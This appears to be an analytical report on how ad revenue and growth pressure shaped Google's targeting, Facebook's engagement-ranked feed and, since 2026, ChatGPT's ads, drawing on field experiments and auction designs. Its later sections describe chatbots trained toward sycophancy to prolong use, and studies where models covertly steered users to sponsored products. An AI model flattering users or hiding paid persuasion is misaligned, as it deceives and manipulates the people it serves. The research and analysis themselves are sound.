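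The new system needed a tracking cookie, a small file that lets a company recognize the same browser on different websites. Google had not previously used one on AdSense, its network of partner sites, according to Saylor Academy's *Profiling and Privacy*. The system sorted users into about 30 broad interest categories and 600 narrower ones. People could edit their categories or opt out, but Google turned the system on by default.

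Google made the announcement during a financial crisis, but the crisis does not seem to have prompted it. Google was not short of money in 2009, when its profit rose by half to $6.5 billion. It had also won a bidding war for DoubleClick in 2007, before the worst of the crisis, agreeing to pay $3.1 billion for a business built on this kind of targeting.

Crain argues that Google adopted profiling because it was a rich company that had to keep growing and feared falling behind. Google went public in 2004, and its new shareholders expected profits to keep rising. Search's share of online advertising had stopped growing, so targeted banners were an obvious market to enter. Yahoo and Microsoft were moving into it too, and social networks such as Facebook were collecting personal details that Google lacked.

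Google's interest in personal data began before 2009. In 2003 it applied for a patent on ways of inferring information about users to target ads. By 2004, according to the S-1, advertisers could limit their campaigns to particular neighborhoods or cities. Wojcicki's word "mainly" also allows for some use of personal data before 2009. But Google was already profitable when it applied for the patent, and a patent application does not show that a company used the method. Targeting ads by location also reveals much less about someone than recording the sites they visit.

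### The dispute over Zuboff's theory

In *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), a review of Zuboff's book, Morozov accepts that she shows why companies funded by ads want ever more data, but objects that she does not explain how the digital economy as a whole produces value. He argues that readers need such an explanation to judge whether surveillance capitalism is worse than other ways of making money from information.

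His criticism also weakens the case for blaming the crash. Zuboff treats Google's turn to behavioral advertising as a break with an earlier, more benign way of doing business. If ordinary competition for profit is enough to make companies collect data, they will do it in booms as well as busts, and DoubleClick's history fits that view.

Lucas also reports Morozov's objection that data isn't scarce, so a company that records someone's behavior doesn't take it away from them. Lucas argues that because nobody can use data up, it is impossible to separate the data Google "reinvested" in its service from the surplus it exploited. Google can use the same search log to improve spelling corrections and to predict which ad somebody will click on. If Lucas is right, it is hard to say when Google began to extract a surplus, let alone link that date to the crash.

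Zuboff's defenders can reasonably reply that her argument needs only a difference between two purposes, not a line between two amounts of data. Google can use a search log to improve results for the user or to predict clicks for the advertiser. From 2002, its income depended heavily on those predictions, so it had a financial reason to learn as much as possible about its users. On this reading, the system of 2009 extended a practice that had begun soon after the crash.

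The reply saves part of her theory but weakens the claim about the bust. Under it, any use of behavior to choose ads counts, even a tally of clicks on each ad, which is far less intrusive than following people around the web. The timing also weakens the claim, because Google made a profit in 2001, before it started charging by the click. The emergency had therefore eased by the time its income came to depend on predicting clicks. Competition may also have been a cause, since the company GoTo had developed paid search ads before Google entered the market.

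### Separate answers for advertising and targeting

The bust explains part of Google's dependence on advertising. Google had started selling ads before the crash and would probably have sold more of them anyway, because other search engines depended on ads and its licensing business was small. But it had little more than a year's cash, and stock investors no longer wanted unprofitable internet companies, so it had to set aside its founders' doubts about advertising. The crash probably made Google expand its advertising faster. Nobody can say how much faster, because we can't observe a Google that kept its easy access to capital.

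The bust explains much less about behavioral targeting. DoubleClick developed it when capital was abundant, and Google introduced it across the web eight years after becoming profitable. The bust may have contributed indirectly. It made paying only for clicks more appealing to advertisers, which made predictions about users more valuable. It also weakened DoubleClick. A private equity firm bought the company in 2005 for about a tenth of its peak market value, and Google agreed to buy it two years later.

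The pressure argument tends to combine two separate risks for AI companies. A shortage of cash may lead a company to start selling ads or sell more of them. But Google's ads became more intrusive when it was rich and its shareholders wanted growth, and an AI company that sells its shares to the public could come under the same pressure with or without a bust.

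## Did Facebook's share-price fall produce the engagement-ranked feed?

Facebook went public on May 18, 2012, at $38 a share. By September 4 the price had fallen as low as $17.55, and the company had lost more than $50 billion in market value, according to *Facebook stock slide continues* (2012). Over the next few years it filled its mobile app with ads and became the best-known example of a company that ranks posts by engagement, meaning measures of use such as clicks, comments and time spent. The fall in the share price probably sped up the introduction of mobile ads. But Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw before it went public, and it made its most criticized change to the ranking in 2018, when it had plenty of money.

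### A falling share price at a rich company

Investors' main worry was that Facebook's users were moving to phones, where it earned almost nothing. According to its prospectus, as quoted by the mobile industry site The Fonecast, 488 million people used Facebook's mobile products in March 2012. The company expected mobile use to grow faster than use on computers, but it had never shown ads on phones until that month, so anyone who switched from a computer to a phone saw fewer ads. *Facebook 3Q results show mobile ad growth* (2012) reports that in October Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told analysts it was a myth that the company couldn't make money on mobile. He said it had looked true earlier in the year "because we hadn't started trying yet".

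Facebook was not short of capital. Facebook (2012) reported $10.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, up from $3.9 billion nine months earlier, mainly because it had raised $6.8 billion by selling shares. It kept 30% of its revenue as operating profit. It reported a net loss of $59 million for the quarter only because of an unusually high tax charge, and its operations still brought in $250 million in cash.

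Facebook kept this money when its share price fell, and the people who had paid $38 a share bore the loss. A fall in valuation would affect a private company like OpenAI much more directly, because it still has to sell shares to cover its costs.

A low share price did hurt Facebook in some ways, because it used shares to pay employees and buy companies. Share-based pay was an expense of $179 million in the third quarter, and Facebook issued another $250 million of shares for acquisitions in the quarter it completed its purchase of Instagram. When its share price halves, a company has to issue twice as many shares to provide the same value. Managers therefore had good reason to want the price to recover, but Facebook could pay its bills without a recovery.

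### What Facebook changed

Facebook began putting "sponsored stories", an early form of ad, into mobile feeds in March 2012, two months before its shares began trading, so the fall in the share price can't have caused that decision, although the coming flotation may have. Facebook added several more kinds of mobile feed ad later that year, according to the trade publication Digital Commerce 360.

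Facebook also gave advertisers new ways to use data from outside the site. With Custom Audiences, a shop could upload a list of its customers and show ads to those who had Facebook accounts. Facebook Exchange let advertisers bid to reach people based on their browsing elsewhere on the web. Both had arrived by October, when Zuckerberg said that Facebook was "deeply integrating monetization into our product teams". His statement suggests that he had previously kept those teams further from ad sales.

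Mobile revenue then grew very quickly. Facebook reported in a quarterly filing, quoted by The Next Web (2013), that mobile made up 6% of its ad revenue in the first nine months of 2012 and 14% in the third quarter alone, so most of its mobile revenue to that point had come in that quarter. The share reached 23% in the fourth quarter, according to the company release reprinted in Engadget's *Facebook finishes 2012 on a high note* (2013). A year later it was more than half, Griffith (2014) reported in *Facebook triumphant with mobile, less so with teens*.

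| Quarter | Mobile share of ad revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2012 | 14% | Facebook |
| Fourth quarter of 2012 | 23% | Engadget |
| Fourth quarter of 2013 | 53% | Griffith |
| Third quarter of 2014 | 66% | Facebook |
| Third quarter of 2015 | 78% | Facebook |

Facebook's mobile ad revenue doubled from $152 million in the third quarter of 2012 to $306 million in the fourth, and reached $1.25 billion in the last quarter of 2013. This speed is the best evidence that unhappy investors made a difference, but it is not strong evidence. Growth from almost nothing usually looks fast, and Facebook would have needed mobile ads at any share price once its users had moved to phones.

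Facebook also had little reason to fear that ads would drive people away. An ad-funded company's revenue depends on how long people use the product, how many ads they see in that time (the ad load) and how much each ad earns. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,810 US Facebook users installed browser software that recorded their feeds. About one item in eight was an ad. For some users, the software then hid most of the ads. This cut their ad load by 82%, but they spent only 6% more time on Facebook as a result.

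A nine-year experiment by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which the same paper cites, produced a similar estimate, with each 1% change in ad load changing time spent by about 0.09% in the opposite direction. If Facebook raised its ad load by 10%, people would spend about 1% less time there but still see about 9% more ads. Facebook would then earn more, whatever its financial condition, unless ad prices fell by nearly as much.

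These results don't show that advertising is bad for users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate that people would be worse off if Facebook charged a subscription instead, because they mind paying far more than they mind ads. People also used Facebook less in the long run when the software replaced their targeted ads with ads meant for somebody else. But the subscription estimate assumes the quality of the posts stays the same, and critics of ad-funded platforms mostly object to what companies do to the posts to keep people looking.

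### How a feed ranks posts

An engagement-ranked feed starts with all the posts a user could see, such as recent ones from friends and followed accounts. For each post, software predicts how likely the user is to take various actions. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten of them, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They included replying, retweeting, watching a video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top:

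score = (*w*₁ × *p*₁) + (*w*₂ × *p*₂) + … + (*w*ₙ × *p*ₙ)

Here *p* is the predicted chance of an action and *w* is its weight. The weights matter as much as the predictions. In the hypothetical example below, a user could see a friend's holiday photo or an attack on a politician:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score if every weight is 1 | Score if comments and shares have a weight of 5 |
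|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Attack on a politician | 8% | 6% | 4% | 0.18 | 0.58 |

If likes, comments and shares count equally, the photo ranks first. If the company counts comments and shares five times as much as likes, the political attack ranks well above the photo. This can happen even if people at the company want only more comments, not angrier posts.

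Ranking is worth a great deal to a company that sells ads. Kalra (2025) studied an experiment with 8 million users on a TikTok-like video platform in India. When the platform replaced its ranking with randomly chosen posts, people saw 27% less hateful and otherwise toxic content, but they also used the platform 35% less. A random feed is worse than anything a company would offer, so the 35% drop overstates how much usage a platform would lose by ranking more carefully. It still shows why ad-funded platforms are unlikely to give up ranking.

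### The order of events

Facebook was manipulating its feed before its shares fell. For one week in January 2012, it altered the feeds of 689,003 people to test whether this would change their emotional state, according to *Experiments in Social Media* (2019). The number of positive and negative words people used in their own posts changed by less than 0.1%. But the experiment shows that four months before the flotation, Facebook could already use software to control what each user saw, and was studying how people responded.

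Going public gave managers another reason to care about engagement, because they now had to report it every quarter. Facebook named the share of monthly users who visit on a given day as one of its measures in its discussion of the 2012 results, reposted by TMCnet (2013). In December 2012 it was about 58%, or 618 million out of 1.06 billion. A manager whose pay and reputation depend on the share price will want to keep this figure from falling, however much cash the company has.

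The change that drew the most criticism came in January 2018, when Facebook announced that it would favor "meaningful social interactions" by giving more weight to posts that got people to respond to one another. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) cites the announcement, "Bringing People Closer Together". Facebook was already very profitable by then. It reported holding $15.83 billion in cash and securities in September 2015, with free cash flow of $1.41 billion for that quarter.

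In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents that gave a less flattering account of the same change. They showed that people had been commenting and posting less in 2017 and that managers hoped the new ranking would reverse this. The documents also showed that some of Facebook's researchers later warned that the ranking was rewarding outrage. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) quotes an interview in which Haugen said that a company that optimizes for likes, shares and comments will "continue prioritizing polarizing, hateful content".

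The documents are good evidence of what Facebook's managers knew and worried about, but weaker evidence of what the ranking did to users, because a critic of the company selected them and internal analysts often disagreed. Facebook also changed its ranking for reasons other than raising engagement. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists announced steps to favor trusted news sources (2018), use surveys of what people wanted to see (2019) and favor original reporting (2020).

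This order of events is hard to reconcile with the claim that scarce capital drives companies toward engagement. Facebook was never short of money in these years, and it was very wealthy in 2018, when it made the change because a metric its business depended on was falling. If scarce capital were the cause, Facebook should have relied on engagement most when money was tightest and less as it grew rich. As with Google's turn to profiling, pressure for growth is a simpler explanation than a shortage of money.

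A bust could still have a lasting effect by pushing more companies into advertising. Google, for example, kept its ads after its emergency passed. An AI company that comes to depend on ads because it is short of money will probably still have a reason to maximize engagement years after investors return.

### What people see, and what they want

This would matter little if ranking gave people what they wanted. Milli and colleagues tested whether it does in a February 2023 study of 806 Twitter users. For each person, they collected the ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have put at the top and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then shuffled the two sets together and asked the person about each tweet.

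The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. A standard deviation measures how widely results vary. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. People also felt slightly worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets.

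Readers liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the newest ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. This is good evidence that clicks can be a poor guide to what people want, mainly for political tweets. For everything else, Twitter's ranking did slightly better than no ranking.

Ranking tweets by what people say they want might not solve the problem. When the researchers reordered tweets by readers' stated preferences, readers saw less angry and less partisan tweets, but mostly because the new ranking removed tweets from the other side. They saw about as much hostility toward their opponents as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, so a platform that can choose from all its tweets might do better.

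Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured what a platform would lose by showing people less abuse. They recruited 742 heavy users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, who installed a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid toxic posts and comments for six weeks without telling them when it began. It hid only 7% of the posts and comments these people would have seen, with the following results:

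- Time on Facebook fell by 9%, or 1.3 minutes a day.
- The number of ads people saw fell by 27% on Facebook and 6% on Twitter.
- People spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing.
- Their own posts and comments became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

The shift to other sites matters especially for the argument about competition. If only one platform reduces abusive posts, it loses some of its users' time to rivals, so caution hurts it more than it would if they all acted together. Much of the benefit also goes to people elsewhere, who see fewer abusive posts.

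Any change to a finely tuned feed might reduce engagement. To check this, the researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. There were signs that people would want more money to read hateful posts again, which suggests that seeing them left people worse off. Toxic posts that merely contained swearing had no such effect, and people found them more entertaining than milder versions.

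A less harmful ranking need not reduce use much, however. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternatives on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. Some moved constructive posts up the feed, one also moved hostile ones down, and another added news from reliable outlets. Taken together, they reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. Users also reported slightly worse experiences. But the changes in use were too small for a company to argue plausibly that adopting the alternatives would ruin its business.

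### Weak evidence on political attitudes

It is much harder to show that ranking changes what people believe. The largest tests came from a collaboration between Facebook's owner, Meta, and outside academics during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' usual ranked feed with a chronological one, which showed the newest posts first, and published the results as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* About 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram took part from October to December, according to Princeton SPIA (2023).

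People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both. Their dislike of the opposing party, which researchers call affective polarization, did not measurably change.

Related experiments had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced the content that 23,377 people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes. Another team removed reshared posts. According to a summary by Scimex, a science news service, this reduced content from untrustworthy sources by 31%, but it also left people knowing less about the news and did not significantly affect polarization.

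These null results are solid evidence about the effect of changing one person's feed for up to three months, but they can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking also affects what people write, because those who want an audience learn which posts do well. Participants with a chronological feed therefore still read posts by people who had learned what the ranking favored. An expert quoted by Tech Policy Press also objected that a chronological feed is an unfair comparison because it doesn't limit accounts that post constantly.

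A later experiment found an effect by testing switches both to and from a ranked feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and shifted toward conservative positions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important, according to an excerpt from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Those who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not shift back.

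The likely reason is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the ranking was turned off. If so, the Meta studies may have found no effect because they removed the ranking from people it had already influenced for years. But the new result comes from a single platform, and even there affective polarization did not change. Stray and colleagues did reduce it, by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale of how warmly people feel toward each party. The evidence that ranking for engagement promotes anger and holds attention is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it has made people more extreme.

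### From a feed to a chatbot

A feed can only choose among posts that other people have written, but a chatbot writes its own replies. A company that wants more engagement from a chatbot can therefore change the wording of those replies, for example by training the model to write ones that users approve of. The chatbot can also adapt a reply to what a user has just revealed, while a feed can show something relevant only if a suitable post already exists.

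The harm from chatbots would probably take a different form too. In the social media experiments, hostility between groups made up much of what held attention, and people who saw less of it wrote less of it themselves. A chatbot usually talks to one person in private, so nobody else is there to join in, and making that person angry at strangers would do little to prolong the conversation. Flattery or emotional attachment seems more likely to keep them talking. The privacy also means that nobody else can object to a bad reply.

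Time spent is also worth less to a chatbot company than to Facebook. Showing someone another post costs Facebook almost nothing, while every chatbot reply uses computing capacity. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee and chats for hours may cost the company more than the fee. Many people also come to a chatbot with a task, and a long conversation can mean it has failed to help them. Engagement optimization makes financial sense only if the extra use brings in more than it costs, whether through ads, usage charges or subscribers who stay longer.

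Outsiders will find it harder to measure the effects in chatbots than in social media feeds. Researchers could study Facebook and Twitter without the companies' help because a browser extension can hide or reorder posts, and chronological order gives them a baseline for the ranking. A chatbot's reply has no such neutral version. Researchers can compare one model with another, but usually only the developer can compare the same model before and after it was trained to hold attention.

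## What does advertising do to a chatbot?

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and was selling them in 89 countries by October. The ads appear below the chatbot's answers, and no public evidence shows that they have changed what the model writes. But in experiments, a chatbot told to promote certain products easily steered people's choices, and few people noticed. The main risk to users is therefore that companies will stop keeping ads separate from answers as they come to depend on ad revenue.

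### From "last resort" to 89 countries

In 2024 Sam Altman described ads as a "last resort" for OpenAI and the combination of ads and AI as "uniquely unsettling". Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, contrast those phrases with the industry's later experiments. On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads after all. The announcement, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), came from Fidji Simo, an executive who had once run the Facebook app. It set out five principles:

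- Ads support OpenAI's mission by making AI more accessible.
- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and are always separate and clearly labeled.
- OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- Users can turn off personalization and will always have a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan.
- OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

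OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9 for US adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive plans carried no ads. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), free users could opt out if they accepted fewer messages a day. OpenAI kept ads away from health, mental health and politics, and from users it believed to be under 18. It chose ads based on the conversation's topic and the user's past chats and responses to ads. ChatGPT therefore had behavioral advertising from the start, while Google introduced it across the web nine years after selling its first ads.

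OpenAI's advertising business reached a run rate of $100 million within six weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026), and $1 billion by August 31, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). On October 21 OpenAI added 26 countries, for a total of 89, and said that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, CNA reports.

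In early December, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said ChatGPT ads had reached an annualized run rate of $3 billion. *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that she extrapolated the figure from a single day, Cyber Monday on November 30, and said she did not want to overhype it. That means OpenAI sold about $8 million of ads on one of the busiest shopping days of the year. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts the rate before the holiday season at $2 billion. This is a better guide to normal business and equals about 4% of OpenAI's total run rate.

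OpenAI will probably miss its ad target for 2026. The target was $2.5 billion according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone*, or $2.4 billion according to AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats*. If the run rate rose in a straight line between the reported figures, ads would bring in roughly $0.8 billion to $1 billion this year, less than 3% of the revenue OpenAI expects. A full year of ad revenue at $3 billion would cover 24 days of the company's cash burn.

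### Changes to the ads

The first ads appeared in a shaded box with an obvious "sponsored" label at the top. By October, the box was gone and a less noticeable label appeared off to one side, AdExchanger reports. An OpenAI spokesperson told the publication that "people shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad". The ads are still labelled and separate from the answer, as OpenAI promised. But it also promised that the labels would be clear, and the new design makes an ad easier to mistake for part of the answer.

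OpenAI has also adopted many of the tools that Google and Facebook use. Most advertisers now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as a purchase. OpenAI offers them a pixel, a piece of code on the advertiser's website that reports what visitors do there, so that it's possible to tell whether an ad led to a purchase. It also offers custom audiences, presumably much like Facebook's. OpenAI learns more about its users from advertisers this way, but it doesn't have to show advertisers anyone's chats, so the tools are compatible with the privacy principle. In February it had also promised guardrails against narrow targeting, but outsiders can't easily tell how well these work now that it offers custom audiences.

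In September OpenAI began testing sponsored agents, chatbots that represent a business, with a few US advertisers. In November it introduced tools that let companies deploy agents to talk to prospective customers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Simo had described something similar in January, when she suggested that people might soon be able to ask an ad questions before buying. A sponsored agent's replies are not ChatGPT's own answers, so OpenAI can offer these agents without breaking its rule that ads don't influence answers. But someone who has just asked ChatGPT for neutral advice may not realize that the next replies come from an agent representing a seller.

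The rule is hardest to apply to dots, an OpenAI assistant that acts without being asked and can make purchases. OpenAI has not ruled out ads in dots, although it says it doesn't use information from dots to target ads, according to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant*. When an assistant chooses and pays for a product, an advertiser gains little from appearing beside the answer, so it would want to influence the choice itself.

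### Four ways ads could affect a model

Ads can affect a chatbot's users in four ways, and only one of them leaves the model's behavior alone:

- A company can place ads beside the answer. The model writes its reply as usual and a separate system picks the ad, so the main costs to the user are distraction and the use of personal data.
- It can put ads inside the answer, for example by instructing the model to favor a sponsor. It can also stop doing so by removing the instruction.
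- It can train the model toward commercial outcomes. If the company rewarded replies that led to purchases, the model would learn whatever wording produced them, even if nobody had asked for a sales pitch. People on ad-free plans would be affected too, unless they got a separate model.
- It can try to raise total use. More conversations create more places for ads, which is a reason to train a model to keep people talking, perhaps through sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering them).

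OpenAI says it only places ads beside answers. Its system for bidding on outcomes uses purchases as a signal. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, that signal affects which ad appears and not how the model replies, but nobody outside the company can verify this.

The pressure on OpenAI to increase ChatGPT use depends on how much it wants to earn from ads. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*, reports that the price of showing an ad 1,000 times fell from $60 to $25 within weeks, and asks whether ChatGPT can earn $100 billion from ads by 2030. With 1.2 billion weekly users, a run rate of $3 billion is $2.50 per person a year, which OpenAI could earn at the $25 price by showing each person about two ads a week. Earning $100 billion from the same users at the same price would take about nine ads per person a day. Better targeting could raise the price, and more people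 may join, but OpenAI would probably also need people to use ChatGPT much more.

### An auction for generated text

A search engine sells ads against a short query, but a chatbot's answer can cover several subjects. A travel plan might begin with museums and move on to flights and hotels. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, designed an auction that sells places in such an answer without letting advertisers change it:

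1. The model writes a complete answer without any ads.
2. The system marks places where an ad could go, such as the end of a paragraph.
3. Advertisers have already submitted finished ads and bid on broad subjects, which the researchers call genres, such as airlines or hotels. They never see the user's conversation.
4. Software estimates how likely each genre is to match what the user has in mind at each place.
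5. The system multiplies the bids by these probabilities, fills the places so that the total value is as high as possible, and labels the ads.

Suppose an answer has one place after a paragraph on flights and another after a paragraph on hotels. The software estimates that the first matches airlines with a probability of 80% and hotels with 20%, and that the second matches airlines with 10% and hotels with 90%. Three advertisers bid for each showing:

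| Advertiser | Bid for airlines | Bid for hotels | Value after flights paragraph | Value after hotels paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 10¢ | 0¢ | 8.0¢ | 1.0¢ |
| Hotel chain | 0¢ | 12¢ | 2.4¢ | 10.8¢ |
| Booking site | 6¢ | 8¢ | 6.4¢ | 7.8¢ |

The best arrangement puts the airline after the flights paragraph and the hotel chain after the hotels paragraph, for a total value of 18.8 cents. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, a standard method in auction theory, each winner pays what its presence costs the other bidders. Without the airline, the booking site would have taken the place after the flights paragraph, which is worth 6.4 cents to it, so the airline pays 6.4 cents. The hotel chain pays 7.8 cents by the same calculation. An advertiser's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so it has little to gain by misstating what an ad is worth to it.

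The design is only approximately fair to advertisers. A budget airline would like to avoid business travelers, for example, but a bid on "airlines" covers them too. The best software tested matched people's judgments of where an ad fits reasonably well, with a correlation of about 0.66. With 100,000 advertisers and 100 places, the auction took about 1.25 seconds on a laptop, which is fast enough to be practical.

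This auction protects the answer from advertisers, but not from the company running it. An answer that discusses hotels earns money, while one that suggests staying with a friend earns nothing. A company that trained its model to increase ad revenue would therefore teach it to bring up hotels, even if no advertiser changed the text.

Other researchers propose selling influence over the answer itself. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a food court where restaurants compete for different levels of influence. At a low level, the chatbot mentions a Thai restaurant alongside a competitor. At a high level, it calls the restaurant the best choice and warns that anyone who skips its curry will regret it. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes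 further and proposes selling changes to the model's internal workings. The researchers find the artificial neurons most closely associated with a brand and amplify them while the model writes, so that it recommends the brand more often.

Both proposals are meant to limit annoyance by counting the answer's quality for the user as well as the money. But software would estimate that quality, and a user might like an answer without knowing that someone had paid for its advice. Neither proposal describes what OpenAI does.

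### Do people notice, and does it work?

Salvi and colleagues tested ads inside chatbot answers with 2,012 frequent e-book readers. Each person chose a book from a real catalog, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

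| What the participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

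The accuracy score is zero for anyone who noticed no bias, and most people noticed none. When the chatbot openly tried to persuade them, only 22.3% reported any bias.

When descriptions stayed neutral, people chose sponsored books about as often with a chatbot as with a search engine. The large increase came from letting the model promote a product. The warning and labels lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Telling the model to hide its intentions made it less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books almost twice as often as with the search engine. These results support OpenAI's rule that ads must not influence answers, and suggest that labels are a poor substitute for it.

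The experiment is weaker evidence of harm. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the others on average. If a company sold influence to the highest bidder, the sponsored products could be worse than the alternatives, and a bad loan or insurance policy costs the buyer more than a bad book.

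Earlier research also found that people miss ads inside answers. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zelch and colleagues in which people had difficulty recognizing ads that a model had blended subtly into its answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026) summarizes work from 2025 in which people often failed to recognize personalized ads in a chatbot's replies, and sometimes preferred replies that did not disclose the ads. User satisfaction is therefore a poor safeguard, because a company could hide its ads and see its ratings improve.

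OpenAI's own evidence has the same problem. In March, the company reported that ads had no effect on its measures of trust and that users rarely dismissed the ads. This is somewhat reassuring about ads beside answers, but OpenAI has not published the measures, and users may rarely dismiss ads because they don't notice them.

### Who pays for a free chatbot

OpenAI's strongest argument for ads is that they fund access for people who can't or won't pay. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, according to PYMNTS. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) examines this argument with a mathematical model. It finds that the argument is right about many free users, but that ads also leave subscribers who never see them worse off.

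The model has a single company that offers plans of different quality, ad load and price. Quality can mean a better AI model or a larger message allowance, and each improvement costs more than the last. People differ in how much they value quality, and the company can't tell who values it most. A person's net benefit from a plan is

*θ* × *q* × (1 − *δα*) − *T*

where *θ* is how much the person values quality, from 0 to 1, *q* is quality, *α* is the ad load, from 0 to 1, and *T* is the price. The share of the plan's usefulness that a full load of ads destroys is *δ*, because ads may bias the advice or make people reluctant to share details. The company earns more from ads when there are more of them and when the service is better, since a more capable chatbot can presumably match ads to people more accurately.

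With subscriptions alone, the company offers nothing useful to the half of the population that values quality least. It could sell them a cheap plan, but some people on expensive plans would switch to it. Ads solve this problem by bringing in money from advertisers and making the cheap plan less tempting to people who would otherwise pay more.

Suppose a full load of ads destroys half of a plan's usefulness and brings in a moderate amount of money (*δ* = 0.5, with 0.2 for the part of ad revenue that depends on quality and 0.1 for the part that does not). With quality and prices on a scale of 100, the model gives these results for four people:

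| Value placed on quality (*θ*) | Ad load, if ads are allowed | Useful quality, without → with ads | Price | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 0 → 5 | 0 → 1.75 | 0 → 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 20 → 15 | 11 → 6.75 | 1 → 2.25 |
| 0.8 | 44% | 60 → 43.2 | 39 → 27.6 | 9 → 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 80 → 80 | 56 → 58.5 | 16 → 13.5 |

The person at 0.4 gets a service for the first time, and the person at 0.6 gets a worse one at a much lower price. The person at 0.9 keeps the same ad-free plan but pays more for it, because the cheaper plans have become a worse alternative. In this example about 40% of people gain and 30% lose, but the losses are larger, so the total benefit to consumers falls by about 8%.

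Ji and colleagues also consider a legal limit on ads. A limit makes the cheaper plans more useful, which forces the company to treat its premium customers better. But it also reduces the ad revenue that makes cheap plans worth offering, and a complete ban eliminates it. In some of the cases they study, consumers do best under a moderate limit.

Cheaper computing improves the chatbot, and ads do more harm to a better service. The company therefore shows fewer ads to people on the middle plans and moves some of those people to ad-free plans. Its total ad revenue can still rise if computing becomes cheap enough, because a better chatbot makes the remaining ads more valuable. Falling costs may therefore not make OpenAI less dependent on advertising.

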